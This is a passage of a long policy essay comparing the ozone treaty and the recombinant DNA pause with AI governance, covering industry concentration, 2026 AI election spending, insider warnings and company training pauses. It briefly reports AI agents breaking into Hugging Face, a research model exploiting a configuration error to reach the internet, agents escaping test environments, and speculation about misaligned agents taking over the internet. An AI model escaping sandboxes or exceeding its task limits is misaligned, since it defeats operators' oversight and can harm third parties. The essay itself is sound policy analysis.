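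Company thresholds solve only part of the problem that the experiments exposed. A company can specify a capability and test for it, but the test doesn't show where disaster begins. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to determine the danger line because a line chosen by politicians wouldn't have been credible. A line that a company sets for itself has the same problem, and the company can also move it when a rival gets close. In the Magdeburg experiment, all ten players faced the same threshold of 150 chips and couldn't change it.

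## A few large sources: the ozone treaty and the makers of AI

Climate policy has to change what billions of people do, while AI policy, for now, has to change what perhaps a dozen companies do. That number is closer to the size of the groups in the threshold experiments, which had six to ten members. Having fewer parties should make AI rules quicker to agree on and easier to enforce, but those companies also have a strong reason to fight the rules and plenty of money to do so.

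### Counting the sources

Fossil fuel production is more concentrated than people tend to assume. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, which assigns emissions to the companies that produced the fuel, traces more than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 companies. Five years earlier, it took 38 companies to reach half. The ten largest in 2024 accounted for 27.6 percent, and governments own all or most of each. Saudi Aramco, the largest, accounted for 4.3 percent, while ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips together accounted for 5.5 percent.

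These figures make the problem look smaller than it is, because nearly 90 percent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning what the companies sell. Aramco can't make gasoline that releases no carbon dioxide, so a rule that cuts its emissions has to cut its sales, and then drivers have to find another way to get to work. If Aramco alone pumped less oil, the price would rise and other producers would sell more. Many of the companies' owners are governments that would have to agree to the rule. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, countries that opposed a plan for phasing out fossil fuels at the 2025 UN climate talks control 17 of the 20 largest emitters.

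The number of frontier AI developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Every count includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most include Meta and xAI, and looser ones add several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

AI computing power is also concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75 percent of the systems' total performance and China about 15 percent. Companies owned 80 percent of the total, up from 40 percent in 2019. These shares are rough because the sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power.

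The supply chain behind the computers is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google designs for itself. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them, a position no oil company has ever held in its own industry.

### From spray cans to a treaty

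The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the best-known case of governments dealing quickly with a small industry. The industry made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel hairspray, blow foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont's global share of CFCs was not much smaller than the share of carbon dioxide now traced to the ten largest fossil fuel companies combined.

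In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would become of them. In 1974 they proposed that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

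Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone in the stratosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they were a significant threat, but it told Congress that waiting two or three years for better science was safe and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. The public didn't wait for that science, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies did the same, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned the sprays, and a federal ban on most aerosol uses followed in 1978, four years after the hypothesis.

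Then progress stopped. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to restrict the other uses of CFCs, producers and users formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. They hardly needed it, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped paying for research into alternatives.

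In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, far larger and faster than anyone had predicted. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it, but a "hole" in the sky drew more attention than a slow decline had. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit. A year later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFC production from its 1986 level over about a decade.

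| Counting from | To the US aerosol ban (1978) | To the Montreal Protocol (agreed 1987) | To Montreal in force (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, 1974 | 4 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| First National Academy of Sciences assessment, 1976 | 2 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | – | 2 years | 4 years |

The two years from the ozone hole to the treaty understate how long governments took to act. They had been discussing CFCs for years, and had signed a first convention, which required no cuts, two months before the British scientists published. The 13 years in the middle row are half the 26-year climate lag from the Charney report to Kyoto. This is the closest comparison because both periods run from an official scientific assessment to the first binding cuts.

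Governments strengthened the ozone treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996. The treaty has stopped 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

Part of the reason is that staying out was expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's taking effect, and further rules covered CFC exports and products that contained CFCs. A country that refused to join in the hope of winning CFC business would have had few customers. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that because of these trade measures, once enough countries had joined, each of the others did better by joining too, much like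 the students in Magdeburg who knew the threshold. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after rich countries had created a fund to help with the cost.

### Why did DuPont change sides?

People who cite the ozone treaty usually credit its success to the small number of producers, the existence of substitutes or the fear of skin cancer. All three were present in 1987, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered most, and the order of events is more useful.

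CFC producers were as few in 1980 as in 1986, and for most of that time their small number helped them resist regulation by funding research and lobbying together. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says that DuPont's announcement in 1986 alone broke the industry's united front. After Montreal the producers cooperated again, this time to support the change, and thirteen of them, later seventeen, shared the safety testing of new chemicals. The businesses that used CFCs, from repair shops to electronics giants, were far too varied to organize in this way. Having so few producers evidently helped the industry change quickly once DuPont, its largest member, wanted to, but it doesn't explain why DuPont wanted to.

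Producers expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs. DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s, but customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were legal. In the *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon-Ozone-Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company said it could bring alternatives to market in about five years if it had the right incentives, which meant a rule restricting CFCs.

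Buyers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of what they were buying. To use made-up numbers, if a $600 refrigerator contained $5 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would make the refrigerator 7.5 percent more expensive. The higher price appealed to DuPont. Old CFCs were a poor business because their prices had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade, whereas the new chemicals were hard to make and only a few companies would be able to compete. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute, chemical companies had already responded to the 1974 warning by developing and patenting ways to make one family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

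The rule also sped up the technology. In 1988 producers did not expect to make the main refrigerant substitute on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Officials would have waited longer than necessary if they had based their timetable on the industry's first estimate.

Fear of skin cancer was already strong enough in 1975 to change what people bought. Preventing the disease also made the treaty a bargain for the United States. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites EPA estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have come out far ahead even if it had been the only country to cut CFCs. No government has believed it would gain nearly as much from cutting its carbon dioxide emissions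 alone.

By 1986 the politics had changed. The ozone hole was in the news, CFC use was growing again, and an industry lobbyist and a DuPont manager both thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont knew from experience that rules applying only in the United States would help its foreign rivals. After the 1978 ban, European producers had gone on selling CFCs for spray cans, and DuPont and other US manufacturers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. An international rule would bind those rivals too.

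DuPont said it had followed the science. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper on the company, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month DuPont asked for a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called a "dramatic reversal". Greenpeace uses the letter to show bad faith, but the timing fits the company's account fairly well, because between the letter and the reversal a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone was falling over much of the world, not just over Antarctica. By then commercial interest and new evidence both favored a phase-out, and it's doubtful that anyone at DuPont could have said how much each counted.

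### Few enough to organize

For twelve years, a concentrated industry had resisted wider rules. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are good at this. A member has reason to pay for a common goal if its own share of the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year. A company with a quarter of the industry saves $250 million a year if the rule fails, and can sensibly spend a large part of that on lobbyists. If the rule is worth $10 billion a year to the public, each of about 340 million Americans gains about $29 a year, which is too little for many of them to write a letter supporting it.

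The political scientist James Q. Wilson used this to sort policies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a few companies pay for a rule and everyone benefits a little, the companies fight it and the public hardly notices. Such rules do pass, but usually because an activist or politician rouses people, often with the help of a scandal or a disaster. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics. For the ozone treaty, the disaster was the ozone hole, reported in 1985.

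Most AI safety rules belong in the same category. A carbon tax is harder to pass because oil companies oppose it, and so do many of the voters who would pay it at the gas pump. Requiring OpenAI to test its models more carefully would cost most voters nothing noticeable. In this respect, the politics should be easier for AI than for climate change, even though the AI companies are very rich.

A small industry can also split over regulation. DuPont stood to gain from regulation because it was better than its competitors at developing new chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe describe its alliance with environmentalists as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". AI companies have already split over regulation, and in 2026 both sides spent heavily on American elections.

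### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that wanted light federal regulation. A super PAC can raise unlimited money for elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million by the end of the year, according to NOTUS (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the total in official filings at $50.8 million, but their figure also covered nonprofit groups. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, so two people, a very small group in Olson's sense, supplied about half of the money in the filings.

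Public First, which wants stricter rules, also had rich backers. Its funding came from Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, and in part from Anthropic itself. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and date from just after the November vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

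| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The win rates of 85 and 59 percent are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. An industry analyst told Fortune (2026) that it was the only race up to then in which the two had fought each other. Winning hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give the super PAC another $25 million. In October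 Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again.

By the autumn both networks had mostly withdrawn. According to a count by The Intercept, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports an exception, in which two committees close to the industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

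White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But the crypto industry's main super PAC alone spent $166 million, about two-thirds of the $250 million, so the result is better evidence about crypto than about AI.

It's hard to say what this spending achieved. Bores lost, but Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote the California and Colorado AI laws, both won with Public First's help. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor and then supported the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Even so, Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for the Center for AI Safety and have every reason to claim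 a victory, say in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that it is unclear how much AI affected the races for Congress. More voters cited corruption and the cost of living than AI.

The public was most effective where it had the most to lose. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers, which people can see from the road and associate with higher electricity bills. Wilson's theory would predict this, because a data center's burdens fall on one town, which gives residents a reason to organize. The harm from an AI system that might escape its operators in five years would be spread across everyone, so no single group has as strong a reason to organize.

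Olson's argument predicts the heavy spending by companies in 2026, but not that the side in favor of regulation would spend more. That side did so because some people in the industry funded it, which is a fragile way for the public to get its interests represented. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. His side therefore needs only 41 senators to keep things as they are, so even if both sides spend about the same amount, their fight is likely to lengthen the lag.

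### How long will AI stay concentrated?

The concentration of AI development in a few companies helps regulators only while it lasts. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes how much current policy depends on this concentration. If powerful models need enormous data centers, few companies can build them, and officials know whom to inspect. Officials can also use the amount of computation as an early sign of what a model will be able to do. Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and block their sale.

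Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, doubted that any of this would hold. Nuclear weapons need materials such as enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can find, whereas AI is mostly software. They are right about finished models, which are files that can be copied without leaving a trace in the air, as CFCs do. In 2018 scientists led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. But Afina and Lewis concede that training can take a supercomputer, which is hard to hide. Regulators therefore have their best chance of controlling a model before it exists, and a much smaller one after somebody has published it.

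Falling training costs are the main reason to expect AI to spread. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 140 in five years. The halving time could be as long as 13 months or as short as 5.3, which would make the factor about 25 or 2,600. The Center for a New American Security estimates that training costs fall about a thousandfold in five years. If that is right, a dangerous model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in five years, and thousands of organizations could afford it.

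These figures are from 2024 and describe the cost of staying at a fixed level of capability. The leading companies spend more every year to stay ahead, so a few of them could remain the only makers of the most advanced models while less advanced ones spread. That would be reassuring only if the most advanced models were the only dangerous ones, but a model that can help someone break into a power company is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

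Open-weight models can make the five years much shorter, because people who download one don't have to train it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In late 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average gap at about three months. Open-weight developers may tune their models to the tests in such an index, in which case the real gap is larger. Either gap is shorter than any lag in this field, including the two years from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. If companies keep publishing models this close to the frontier, a treaty that took as long as the ozone treaty would arrive long after people around the world had downloaded the models it was meant to control.

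At that point AI policy would start to look like climate policy, with too many sources for anyone to inspect. It could be worse, because a single AI source might be enough to cause a disaster, while no single car has a comparable chance of destabilizing the climate. By the formula from the six-developer model, six developers who each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.999⁶, or 0.6 percent. For a thousand developers, the risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. As before, this assumes that their chances are independent, which wouldn't be true of users of the same published model.

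A model stored on a hard drive also can't do much without chips to run it. A large model needs expensive hardware, and an operation like the one against Hugging Face needs a lot of it. Governments that had lost control of the models could still monitor the data centers, which would protect against large attacks for longer than against small ones.

### No substitute

AI shares some of the conditions that made the ozone treaty work. There are few producers, and at least one of them supports regulation. The chip supply chain could also serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, since a country that refused to join an AI treaty might find it hard to buy advanced chips. That threat would be weak against China, which is building its own chip industry, and would have no force against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

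AI has no equivalent of the HFCs. A refrigerator stays just as cold with a different gas, so its owner doesn't care which one it uses. But people pay for AI's capability, and a more capable system is also more dangerous if it escapes control. In this respect AI is closer to oil, because the carbon that makes oil useful as a fuel also does the damage.

The resemblance is incomplete because loss of control also requires the system to have goals its operators don't share. An equally capable system without such goals would be a substitute, and much of AI safety research amounts to a search for one. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a candidate called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Nobody has shown that such a system can compete with AI agents, which companies buy because they get things done without supervision.

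The history of CFCs suggests that governments needn't wait for a safe substitute before they regulate. In 1986 manufacturers were already making one alternative, CFC-22, in large quantities, but the others were about five years away, and DuPont had stopped work on them until regulation looked likely. A rule that made unsafe AI systems expensive might revive some neglected research in the same way. But DuPont's chemists had candidates from the 1970s and knew what they were looking for. HFCs, one group of substitutes, later turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. They did spare the ozone layer, though, and a chemist could see why from the formula, because an HFC contains no chlorine. There is no such check for an AI model, so a company that claimed to have built a safe one would have trouble proving it to a regulator or a rival.

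## Warnings from inside: the recombinant DNA pause and the AI companies

The chemists who first warned about CFCs in 1974 worked at a university, and DuPont spent most of the next twelve years resisting wider limits. The climate warnings also came mostly from outside the fossil fuel industry. Keeling worked at a research institute, Charney at a university and Hansen at NASA, while some oil companies studied the problem and kept much of what they learned to themselves. In AI, many of the best-known warnings come from the executives and researchers who build the systems, and their companies have continued to sell them.

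Governments might act sooner on warnings from AI companies because the companies know the technology well, or they might take the warnings for advertising. The closest precedent is from the 1970s, when biologists halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments and the US government issued rules within two years.

### What the insiders have said

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier so that he could speak freely. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, didn't sign, and the signers made no promises.

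By 2026 insiders were asking for something more definite. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also published a statement of support, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers hadn't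 asked anyone to slow down yet, so a company could support them without changing its plans.

Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity within this decade. He added that senior people who spoke moderately to the press expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes his argument that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He didn't think private companies should make that decision alone.

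Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him publicly, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. NDTV quotes another part of his reply, in which he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about what AI systems might become once they were improving themselves.

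Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down, because AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a misaligned group of agents could do. He thought such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers.

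Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but in 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

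In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies doubted their newest models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several of these employees worried that executives would put profit first. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how senior they were or how many colleagues disagreed.

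### How rivals and governments answered

Amodei's rivals mostly agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI promising to accept outside evaluators too, and lists Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who favored a slower pace. Altman had been moving toward this position since July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an interview he gave after the Hugging Face break-in, in which he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

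ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He evidently preferred to let each company decide for itself whether to slow down.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology companies, but it did not limit the speed of development. The insiders had persuaded most of their competitors within days, but they had not persuaded either of the governments that would have to enforce an agreement.

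### What the companies paused

The companies also paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, and they succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra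 because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

Anthropic's newest pause hasn't ended. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as calling six weeks a "substantial" delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay would be longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though it had kept updating its existing models during the autumn.

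Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed something predictable that outsiders could check. The later pauses don't meet that standard either, because each company chose when to stop and OpenAI chose when to start again.

### Why an insider's warning might bring policy sooner

Insiders work with models months before the public sees them, so a government that hears from them can begin preparing before a release or an accident. They can also suggest workable rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and admit evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems could be used to build their successors. Officials could start from a draft like that instead of spending a year learning how the industry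 works. But Hubinger's main fear is about systems that don't exist yet. Insiders can't measure those, though they can offer better guesses than most people.

A warning may also be more believable if it costs the speaker something. Coxon told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in Anthropic would have become his. One way to judge how much this should count is to compare the probability of the warning if the danger is real with its probability if the danger isn't real:

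odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if real) / P(warning if not real)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a senator thinks there's a 20 percent chance the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 4. A company that benefits from having its product seen as powerful might have an 80 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real and a 60 percent chance if it weren't. The ratio is only 1.33, so the company's warning should raise the senator's estimate from 20 to 25 percent. A researcher might have a 10 percent chance of giving up valuable shares to issue the same warning if the danger were real and a 1 percent chance if it weren't. That ratio is 10, so the researcher's warning should raise the estimate from 20 to 71 percent.

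The second calculation gives Coxon's resignation too much weight, because nobody picked him out before he resigned. If one employee in a thousand would quit in alarm over a danger that didn't exist, a company with 5,000 employees would have a 99.3 percent chance of at least one such resignation. Hubinger's agreement and the 1,324 signatures make it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unusual person, although it takes little courage to sign a statement that the chief executive has also signed.

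People who work at AI companies are also self-selected. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. A company that attracts people who already worry about AI will have a worried staff whether or not its models are dangerous. Coxon's sacrifice is therefore strong evidence of his sincerity, but weaker evidence that he was right.

Insiders, unlike outside scientists, can stop the work themselves. Hansen could testify about carbon dioxide, but he couldn't turn off a power station. A pause may delay the harm, though it doesn't bring policy any sooner. A six-week delay in the harm improves the margin by six weeks, even if Congress does nothing. The margin improves by less if a rival uses the time to catch up and then causes the harm itself.

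### Why it might delay policy

The warnings may be good for business, since an executive who says that AI could take over the internet is also saying that it is enormously capable. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was also winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei means what he says, but still doesn't think the industry should police itself. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai are harsher, describing Anthropic's safety campaign as a way to strengthen its market position.

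A slowdown could suit the leading company, since an agreed limit on speed makes it harder for others to catch up. Rules that require audits and risk assessments also burden a large company less than a small one. But Amodei holds some positions that a company seeking only favorable rules would oppose. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits.

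Other evidence of motive is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware, but investors can sue over a danger left out, so companies have a legal reason to list every one they can think of. The 15.9 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November may not show that investors rewarded the training delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says that Amodei published his essay that night, and if so, the market had already closed.

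Voluntary steps can also make a law seem less urgent. Altman said after the September essay that companies needn't wait for legislation to start building confidence in their safety. That's true, but a government that would rather not legislate can treat those steps as a reason not to. If a pause delays the harm by ΔH and the law by ΔR, the margin changes by ΔH − ΔR. If a six-week pause delayed the harm by six weeks but led Congress to put off a law for a year, the margin would shrink by 46 weeks.

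The rules companies write for themselves may also be weaker than the ones they recommend to legislators. Amodei suggested that the law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The same day, Anthropic announced a waiting period of its own, of 14 days. He could fairly reply that a company that waited three months while its rivals didn't would soon lose its lead, and that this is why he wants a law. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better.

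The public may find it hardest to understand why people who issue these warnings keep building AI. Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts the best recruits, and its competitors copy it. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that its racing to build superintelligence gives everyone else a reason to race too.

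A person can believe that AI is very dangerous and still build it without being a hypocrite. If they think every developer is very dangerous, as in the worse case of the six-developer model, they could reasonably conclude that quitting would achieve almost nothing. But voters see only that people who call AI deadly are still selling it.

### Does the public believe them?

The closest experiments are about other topics. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest. Coxon's resignation should have had the same advantage, but Amodei's call for a slowdown would have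 it only among people who thought a slowdown would hurt Anthropic.

In two large online surveys published in 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked Americans to read about a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy, and varied how much energy the researcher used personally. People found the researcher much less credible if the researcher had a large carbon footprint, and were less inclined to follow the advice. In a later study, the same team found that much of this effect went away if the researcher had since cut back. The AI counterpart of a large footprint is working at a frontier developer. If the comparison holds, people who leave, as Coxon did, should be more convincing than people who stay, although those who stay have newer information.

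Surveys show that many people accept the warning without trusting the companies. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 American adults about the one-sentence statement on extinction, and estimated that 59 percent of the public agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. That summer YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter rules, and 82 percent said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. Neither survey shows whether the signers changed anyone's mind, since people may already have been afraid of AI.

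Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closer to measuring an effect in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, at least briefly, without making them less concerned about present harms. The experiments did not test whether it mattered who delivered the warning.

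Public belief matters less to the lag than it might seem. Voters already favored caution in 2023 polls, yet three years later the president could still turn down a slowdown without obvious political damage. The biologists of the 1970s hardly needed public support, because they could get a pause and then a set of rules from institutions they already worked with.

### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species. They cut the DNA with enzymes that recognize particular sequences, attached it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the foreign genes along with its own. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned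 him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Nobody knew whether bacteria with genes from a tumor virus could spread or make anyone ill.

In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about the new methods and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who had chaired the meeting, published the request as a letter in *Science* that September. The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a second letter. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. They acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk with very little data. Several of them, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the plasmid method together,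 were asking for a halt to work in their own field.

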